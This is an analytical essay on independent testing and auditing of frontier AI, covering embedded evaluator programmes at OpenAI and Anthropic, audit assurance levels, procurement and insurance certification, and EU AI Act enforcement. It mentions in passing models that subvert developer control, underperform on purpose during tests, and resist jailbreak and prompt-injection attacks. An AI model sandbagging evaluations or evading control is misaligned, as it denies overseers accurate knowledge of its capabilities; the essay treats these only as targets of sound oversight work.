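In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outsiders to work inside frontier developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind AEF-1, responded on 18 September with an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five requirements:

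- Evaluators must be independent, with full editorial control, no significant other business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms. A developer may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
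- Developers must not retaliate over unflattering results, whether by suing or by cutting off funds.
- Evaluators need the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. Customers' sensitive data can stay off limits.

More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Many other signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if developers agreed. The letter is not binding, but METR, SecureBio and Transluce have already begun using the more detailed AEF-1. This commits the evaluators to disclosure, though developers can still refuse the conditions.

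A related problem is that two reports can both be called audits even though one auditor saw far more than the other. This could happen, for example, when auditors check a company's claim that it tested the final version of a model for biological risks and found none. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to address this problem.

At level 1, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. She could conclude that the test results, if genuine and complete, support the claim about that particular model. Brundage and colleagues consider this level the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for every frontier developer.

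At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the organisation. She might interview the testers, compare their records with the launch documents and find that staff had been using a riskier model internally. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

At level 3, auditors take still less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. Only at level 4 could they rule out significant deception by the developer, such as faking records or hiding a second model. Neither level is feasible yet, so no audit that a developer can buy today can rule out such deception.

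The paper also proposes that audit conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. A finding about a model's safeguards can become misleading within days if the company updates the model or the software around it. Other proposals include waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that checks the auditors. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, so it too partly describes the market evaluators would like.

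METR's four-company pilot came after the paper. The pilot probably goes beyond level 1, since METR examined internal use at each company as well as individual models, but it depended on information the companies chose to share.

### What OpenAI promised and what it arranged

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had said it would bring independent evaluators inside the company, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". He didn't define the phrase, but METR offered a reasonable definition in October. It said evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones.

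OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed up four organisations, each with a separate task.

| Organisation | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement |
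| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid, with one public report |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

The programme gives outside assessors more access than an ordinary testing contract does. OpenAI's post, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers among the resources assessors may receive, depending on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to follow models through training, testing and internal use, which is impossible for evaluators who get only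 a finished model and a week's notice.

The outside evaluators still work under restrictions that employees don't face. OpenAI approves in advance which of its staff may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale. She told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (carried by Boise State Public Radio), that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all.

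The rules on how evaluators can use what employees tell them matter as much as which employees they can talk to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, includes Apollo's terms. If an engineer told an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers would presumably not learn what the engineer had said.

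A company has good reason to want a casual remark checked before an outsider publishes it, since the remark can be wrong. A list of approved contacts is harder to defend, because people management wouldn't think to include may know about problems it has missed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms at any of the four. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

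Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which is broader than the short list of reasons for removal that the AI Evaluator Forum would accept. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model deceives its testers, it would have to leave that out of the public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above OpenAI's management, receives the complete version and would see the finding there. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions to the committee.

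OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments. Such a check would be an audit in the ordinary sense, and would be the most relevant to a compliance gap.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from independent assessment because the company will contribute to the product it is assessing. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults during training, which may do more for safety than another critical report.

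In response to criticism that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and share what it learned. The company added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

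OpenAI is right that the industry has not agreed on a standard, but the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier. OpenAI could have adopted them or explained which ones were impractical. Its reply also does not address the main complaint, since critics were comparing the programme with the employee-like access that Altman himself had promised.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the comparison publicly. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face inquiry, called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three may hold a grudge, and Boise State Public Radio reported only their side in detail. But Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, also says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like'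 access".

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, at least for Transluce, and the evidence suggests the same for Apollo. Altman gave no deadline, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. It plans to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. If those terms still exclude internal discussions and unapproved staff, the first phase will be hard to describe as a step towards what he promised. OpenAI says the programme supports its obligations under the White House Accord, which are looser than Altman's pledge.

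### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In mid-September, Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership, with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Accenture's evaluators are to have employee-like access, according to NPR, which on paper is more than OpenAI has given anyone. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. Neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions about it.

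The two developers have therefore fallen short of the Forum's conditions in different ways. OpenAI chose at least two evaluators, METR and Transluce, that take no payment from it for their assessments, but it restricted what they can see. Anthropic offered wider access to Accenture, which makes money when Anthropic's products sell, so a critical report could damage Accenture's other business even if nobody at Anthropic asked for changes to it.

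Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid entirely in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. That is a fair defence of METR's personal connections, which it disclosed, but a weaker one of Accenture's commercial ties, since Anthropic could have hired a firm that wasn't helping to sell its products.

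## Testing duties in customer, insurance and user contracts

Evaluators mostly have to accept a developer's terms, but a large customer can set its own. It can refuse to buy an AI product unless the supplier has tested it to a named standard. The supplier must then meet the standard under its contract with that customer and can lose money if it doesn't, although the standard stays voluntary for everyone else.

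Suppose a bank buys an AI agent to answer customers' questions. The contract requires the supplier to hold a current certificate under a named standard. The supplier must send the bank the assessor's report every year, and the bank may send in its own auditor if the report seems inadequate. If the certificate lapses, the supplier has thirty days to restore it, which lawyers call a chance to cure. If it fails to do so, the bank can terminate the contract and claim damages for any loss the breach caused.

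Any of these terms can be weak. A clause that asks for "industry-standard testing" gives a court little to check. An audit right is little use to a bank that has nobody able to judge a red-teaming report. Damages are hard to win because the bank has to show that the missing test caused its loss. The threat to terminate therefore usually matters more. A member of the public harmed by the agent normally can't enforce the bank's contract.

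### The payment-card precedent

Card companies have run a system of this kind for about twenty years, as described in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020). Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council that maintains the PCI Data Security Standard, a list of 12 requirements for anyone who handles card data. To keep their membership, banks must show the card brands that they comply. Shops must show their banks that they comply, or they can lose the accounts through which they take card payments. Losing that account could force an online shop to close.

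The council also approves the outside assessors. Once a quarter, every shop fills in a questionnaire about its own security and has an approved company scan its systems remotely. Shops with more than six million transactions a year must also have an on-site audit, in which an assessor inspects databases and interviews staff. Shops with more than one million sometimes need one too. Most online shops are smaller and don't have on-site audits.

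Firms that had passed PCI assessments still lost data. Target leaked the details of 40 million cards in 2013 although it was marked as compliant. Two payment processors, Heartland and RBS WorldPay, suffered large breaches after qualified assessors had passed them, according to Digital Transactions' *It's Not Perfect, But PCI Helps Secure Card Data, Study Finds* (2009). The PCI council replied that a fully compliant company can't be breached, so a breached company can't have been compliant (Vijayan, 2015). On that reasoning, a certificate gives a shop no defence after a breach, because the breach itself proves that the shop had broken its contract.

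Most of the figures in the standard's favour come from Verizon, which sells these assessments. Its 2009 study found that 81% of breached organisations subject to the standard had not been complying beforehand. For comparison, *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study* (Dissent, 2010) reported Verizon's finding that only 22% of organisations complied when first assessed, so 78% did not. The two samples differ, but if most firms were failing anyway, a figure of 81% among breached firms is not surprising.

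Verizon's 2010 study made a more useful comparison and found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant. In a survey sponsored by the security vendor Imperva, 64% of compliant firms reported no card breach in the previous two years, compared with 38% of the others, according to Dark Reading (2011). Compliance probably helps, but firms that take the trouble to comply may also be better run in other ways, and neither comparison can separate the effect of compliance from the effect of better management.

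Certified firms get breached partly because many fall out of compliance after certification. Verizon found that only 29% of companies still fully complied less than a year after an assessor had validated them (Violino, 2015). Companies that failed an interim check in 2016 lacked on average 13% of the required controls, many of them basic (Verizon, 2017).

The check itself can also be poor. Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate security faults, 29 of which a remote scan should be able to find. They ordered scans from six commercial services costing between $250 and $2,995 a year. All six certified versions of the shop that still had major faults, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. Some services found a database open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure, and certified the shop anyway. The researchers then ran their own lighter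 scan on 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. They did not test on-site audits, which may well be more rigorous.

AI has no equivalent of the card brands, which can expel a shop from the card system and leave it with few other ways to take payment online. An AI developer that loses one demanding customer can sell to a less demanding one, so a threat to leave would work only if the customer were very large.

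### What the US government asks of AI suppliers

The US government is such a customer, and in October 2026 its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), began using a standard clause for AI. The clause grew out of policy from 2025. That July, the president signed an order to stop agencies from buying models with built-in ideological bias, and in December the White House budget office issued guidance that required AI contractors to document and disclose more, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

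The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and required a supplier to hand over, on request, existing documents such as system cards, the model's known biases and limitations, and the methods it had used to test for bias. The government could also run its own benchmarks on the live system at any time and keep the questions secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a supplier to tune its model to the test, but it also makes a bad result hard to dispute. In June, GSA added a duty to explain the basis for a finding of non-compliance.

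Suppliers objected to much of the March text, and GSA rewrote it twice.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which contracts | Any for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Model developed and monitored in line with those principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
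| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier pays, up to a cap, if it fails to fix the problem after written notice | Supplier pays up to 25% of the affected order |

The government kept its right to test in the final wording, which allows automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It can also suspend a system at any time, which is a strong remedy because, unlike a claim for damages, it doesn't require proof of a loss.

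The evidence that suppliers must produce is weaker. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note from the law firm Wiley, says that a contractor demonstrates compliance by passing the terms on to subcontractors, collecting their attestations and documenting its own due diligence. An attestation is a subcontractor's signed statement about its own conduct. The contractor can also rely on audit or certification material that a subcontractor already has, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Unless the government uses its right to test, it may know little more about a model than what the developer has chosen to certify.

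Many contractors don't build the models they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued on behalf of sellers that a firm integrating someone else's model can't force the developer to disclose information or change its standard terms. The Coalition asked for an exemption from liability when the developer refuses to cooperate. It has an interest in a lighter clause, but the problem is real, because a frontier developer can refuse a small contractor's request for red-teaming records and lose very little business. GSA made a partial concession to the sellers, requiring "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors but leaving the main contractor responsible for complying with the clause.

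A duty to report changes may prove more useful than any of the paperwork. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. The duty covers updates made after a certificate or a launch-day test, but the contractor still has to notice the change and decide that it is material. A contractor with actual knowledge of a material violation of the clause has 72 hours to report it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

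GSA is mainly concerned with protecting government data and getting accurate answers. The March draft did not require tests of whether a system could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also said that a system must not refuse a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies", which could have conflicted with refusals that a developer had added under its safety framework. The June draft narrowed the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. A federal buyer that wants evidence about dangerous capabilities would need to request it separately or run its own tests, perhaps with help from CAISI.

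### What an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate proves

Private customers often have less expertise than the government and ask for a certificate instead. They can ask a frontier developer for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained this certification, two months after Amazon Web Services announced it for several of its AI services.

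Such a certificate shows that an outside auditor examined how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work, and found that these practices met the standard for the services listed. The auditor did not have to try to bypass the model's refusals, and a developer can hold a valid certificate even if its biology test is far too easy.

The list of services also matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when an assessment leaves out major risks. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but here she describes a fault in her own industry's product.

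AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to a test of the product. The company behind it, AIUC, also sells insurance. When AIUC launched in July 2025, its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. The idea is that an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes damage, so it has a reason to demand good tests and keep checking.

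According to *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing on AWS Marketplace, auditors test the agent before certification, review the company's operational controls once a year, and repeat the technical tests at least every quarter to keep up with new methods of attack. The standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones, so two certified companies can differ a good deal in what they have done. LRQA, an assessment company that works with AIUC, says the quarterly tests involve thousands of simulated attacks. The risks covered include jailbreaks, false answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

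LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. All three sell business software or voice agents, and none is a frontier developer like those that signed the Seoul commitments. ElevenLabs says certification allowed "leading insurers" to cover its voice agents, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. This is an example of an insurer acting on test results, though the account comes from a company advertising its certificate. It omits the price and limits of the cover, and whether the insurers would have refused it without the certificate.

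An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore evidence that a particular agent withstood a set of attacks during a particular quarter. Customers should check that the audit covered the agent, tools and model version they intend to buy, and ask how hard the attacks were. Card-payment scans are also quarterly, yet the six scanning services certified a shop with many known faults.

AIUC may also have a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors and has a business selling insurance against the same risks, as Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out. (Mindgard also sells AI security testing.) Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives it a reason to want rigorous testing, since AIUC itself would bear the losses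 on badly tested agents. That argument is reasonable if AIUC carries much of the risk, but weaker if other insurers carry most of it or if certification fees bring in more than claims cost.

Even an insurer with the right incentives will care most about losses it expects to pay, so insurance gives companies a good reason to test for common failures but little reason to spend months testing for rare catastrophes. A voice agent that promises customers refunds they aren't owed could produce hundreds of claims. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the harm would far exceed any policy's limit, and the insurer would pay only up to that limit.

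AIUC-1 may spread faster through accountants than through insurers. AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, have announced a service that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination of a company's data controls that many business customers already request. Buyers could ask for tests of an AI agent through a procedure they already know. As with ISO/IEC 42001, customers will learn little if they ask only whether a supplier has the certificate.

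### The Appia Foundation's plan for common criteria

Customers who want more than a yes-or-no answer about testing need criteria that different assessors would apply in the same way. The Appia Foundation, launched on 17 June 2026, plans to write such criteria. Its members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the certifier Nemko, the insurance company Armilla AI, and industrial firms such as Siemens. The Linux Foundation's (2026) list of initial members did not include Anthropic, Amazon, Meta or xAI.

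Appia's specifications will have two layers. One will turn international standards into requirements and guidance, and the other will set out how assessors check compliance. The specifications will also be modular, so a company will need an assessment only for the parts that apply to its role. If a model developer shows that it meets the relevant modules, its customers can reuse the evidence when their own products are assessed.

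This could solve the problem the Coalition described to GSA. A contractor would no longer have to ask a frontier developer for private records, because the developer would already have produced evidence in a form every customer could use. A hospital's software supplier, for example, could pass on a developer's red-teaming results and pay to test only what it had added.

Reusing evidence is risky because the supplier may have connected the model to a medical database or changed its instructions, and either change can invalidate a result that was correct for the model alone. The Linux Foundation says the scheme will keep "clear boundaries of accountability", but that will depend on specifications Appia has not yet published. They would need to state which changes invalidate an earlier result.

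Appia's members write the specifications themselves, in working groups open to all of them, according to Nemko Digital, part of the certifier. Its announcement presents early membership as a chance to shape the criteria. This arrangement draws on the members' practical knowledge, but it also means that companies selling models, assessments and insurance will decide together what counts as a pass. Armilla's chief executive says shared criteria will let underwriters price AI risk. That is plausible, but his company also needs such criteria to sell its product. OpenAI argues that Appia's work will help third parties check conformity and let institutions in different countries trust each other's results. Appia can't make anybody use the criteria, so they will bind a developer only if customers, insurers or governments write them into contracts or rules.

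### Terms of service that keep testers out

Contracts can also prevent testing. To open an account with a chatbot, users must accept the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid them to bypass its safeguards. Developers need some rule like this against criminals, but red teams test safeguards by trying to bypass them. A university researcher who gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen may lose her account, or fear a lawsuit, for work that the developer pays its own contractors to do.

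In 2024 scholars proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test in good faith. Its legal part would protect testers from being sued for breaking the developer's terms, and its technical part would stop the developer from closing their accounts. According to Princeton's blog Freedom to Tinker, many speakers supported the idea that October at a workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The speakers pointed out that software security already has legal protection for outside testers, established ways to report flaws and rewards for finding them.

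Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test software for a living, told the workshop that the rules for reporting software flaws are well established but that he had to improvise with AI. If he finds a flaw in a model that other companies build into their products, it isn't clear whether he should tell only the developer or those companies too. A safe harbour that doesn't settle this might protect the researcher but leave the flaw unfixed in hundreds of products.

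The best objection to protecting researchers is that a developer can't tell a researcher from an attacker by reading their prompts, and an attacker who got caught could claim to have been doing research. A developer could reduce this risk by protecting only people who registered beforehand, promptly reported what they found and kept any dangerous output private. But registration would have to be open to critics, or it would give the developer another way to choose its testers.

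Developers have mostly granted access by invitation. At the workshop, Lama Ahmad described OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, through which the company asks outside experts to look for new risks, and its partnerships with specialist assessors such as the government institutes. The embedded programme of November 2026 gives deeper access, but also by invitation. These arrangements protect the people OpenAI has selected, on terms it has negotiated, but don't give uninvited researchers the general protection that the safe-harbour proposal called for.

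GSA's clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click, so the federal government can run its assessments on a chatbot it has bought even if the ordinary terms forbid them. A university that buys a few hundred accounts can ask for the same right, but the developer has little reason to agree.

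## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, the European Union's AI Act requires tests that no single customer is big enough to insist on. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most powerful of these models have had to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the wording. A provider is a company that places its model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters.

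These duties cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. A company can check its own training records against that threshold, which it couldn't do with the scope clause of the White House pledge. A model also stays covered after a rival releases a stronger one. But outsiders can't see the training records, and a small model trained on a large one's output could be dangerous yet fall below the threshold.

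### Three routes to compliance

A provider can show that it complies with Article 55 by following an approved code of practice, by meeting a harmonised European standard once one exists, or by persuading the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after independent experts had spent nine months drafting it. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is only for providers whose models have systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) states that following the safety and security chapter is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could follow it fully and still lose a case. The main benefit of signing is that a company knows in advance which text the AI Office,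 the Commission department that supervises these models, will hold it to.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under Article 55 but must work out its own way to meet them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the differences. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a company either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. So a company that refuses to sign will probably still have to answer questions about the code.

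Developers can't yet use harmonised standards to show that they comply. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that meets one is legally presumed to comply, which is better protection than the code gives. So far the standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or biometrics, and their work is late. The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, according to a Council of the EU document. The final amendments instead set dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

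Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. But there appears to be no harmonised standard for testing those models either. The code allows signatories to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, but this is little help for red-teaming while the ISO/IEC volume on it is unfinished.

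### What the safety chapter requires

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. A signatory first writes a safety framework much like those companies promised in Seoul, but with deadlines. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

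The framework must define levels of risk, specify the safeguards each level requires, and include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far. At least once a year after launch, the company must also review whether it followed the framework and document any failures and the reasons for them, in a written record that an investigator could request.

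The chapter provides for two kinds of testing. In the lighter kind, the company runs tests such as automated benchmarks at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, including its development. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of computing power, a stage of training or the moment when more people get access. The company must justify the points it chooses. These tests don't have to meet the chapter's detailed quality rules.

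Before the model goes on the market, the company must carry out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every signatory must cover any systemic risk it finds, as well as four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

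An appendix sets the quality rules for this assessment. Testers must use methods at least as good as the state of the art and include some open-ended testing to look for behaviour nobody predicted. They must try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and reduce the chance that the model underperforms on purpose. The company must give them suitable access, which may include the model's internal workings, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most risks and methods.

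Some of this is still open to interpretation. "Adequate" and "appropriate" occur throughout the chapter, much as "as appropriate" does in the Seoul text. What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time. If one company develops a much better test for biological uplift, the others will find it hard to justify the old one. But if the whole industry is weak at something, as Stelling and colleagues found it was at setting thresholds, then matching the best available practice is a low standard.

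### When outsiders must test

A full assessment must include tests by qualified, independent external evaluators, with the same kind of access and time. The Seoul signatories had only agreed to consider outside evaluations, so this is a considerable change on paper. The Future of Life Institute summarises the two exceptions in its comparison of companies' external testing.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The company has to show that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, that the ways the model could cause harm are not materially different, and that the company knows of no other difference likely to raise the risk. This would normally exempt a smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model. The exception follows the same logic as the Frontier Model Forum's relative assessment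 and has the same weakness near a threshold.

The second exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. There are so few evaluation organisations that a company could search in good faith and still not find one. It could also drive good evaluators away by offering terms they refuse, such as a veto over publication. The AI Office would need to see the company's correspondence with evaluators to know which had happened.

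The company reports the results to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The public may see much less, because a signatory has to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### An ordinary update

Suppose a signatory puts a model on the EU market in March after a full assessment. In June it trains the model further on programming tasks, lets it work longer on each problem, and plans to release the updated model under the old name with a new date.

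The company can't avoid the rules by saying that this isn't a new model. The chapter applies throughout the original model's lifecycle, which includes further work by the same provider under the Commission's guidelines.

The update probably reaches one of the company's trigger points, so staff run automated benchmarks. They must then decide whether the change materially undermines the reasons the company gave in March for accepting the risk. Suppose the model's success rate on hard hacking challenges has risen from 40% to 60%. The company should reassess the cyber risk in full before customers get the update. The higher score rules out the exception for equally safe models, so the company needs outside evaluators for the cyber tests. It can reuse its March work on biological weapons if nothing relevant has changed.

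If the score has risen from 40% to 42%, the company may reasonably conclude that its March reasoning still holds and release the update without a full assessment or any outside involvement. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company must generally still send the AI Office an updated report every six months. A score of 48% would be harder to judge, and the company would judge it first. The AI Office can disagree, but probably only after the update is on sale, and only if it learns about the result.

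Three or four updates of this size could add up to a large change. The six-monthly report is the main protection against that, but six months is a long time at the current pace of model development, as UK AISI's two rounds of tests on Claude Mythos Preview showed.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of full signatories in August 2025 included 26 organisations, most of them too small to have a systemic-risk model. The frontier developers divided as follows.

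| Position | Companies | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Anthropic welcomed the code's aims; Google signed but warned that it could slow AI in Europe |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | It supported AI safety but called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation |
| Refused | Meta | It said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |
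| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | None given publicly, as far as is known |

Cohere and IBM also signed. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to apply the code consistently, according to Commission text quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering.

Meta's objection has some merit on outside testing. Article 55 requires model evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do either. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate", so the firm duty comes from the code. Yet ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said in Lisbon in November 2026 that using external experts to test very capable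 models is an obligation under the Act. No court has decided whether she or Meta is right. If she is, Meta gained little by refusing to sign the code. Otherwise, it can choose to test its models alone as long as it tests them well.

A company that refuses to sign the voluntary code because the code's legal status is uncertain has no agreed text to cite when the AI Office asks what the company has done.

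### What the Commission can do to a provider

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to fix problems or reduce risks. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

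The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation can bring a fine of the same size, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company therefore can't lower its maximum fine by hiding a bad test result.

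The power to evaluate goes further than anything private evaluators or the British and American institutes have obtained by agreement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is close to what Sam Altman promised outside evaluators but has not yet delivered. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it doesn't learn what the testers tried.

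The Future of Life Institute (2026) had argued in April for this depth of access. It cited METR's test of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its set-up would not have caught a model underperforming on purpose. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the answers has little chance of catching such a model.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but many of the most experienced evaluators have worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in that time. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to choose between evaluators with recent ties to the industry and less experienced ones.

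In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. In ordinary cases, it first sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply.

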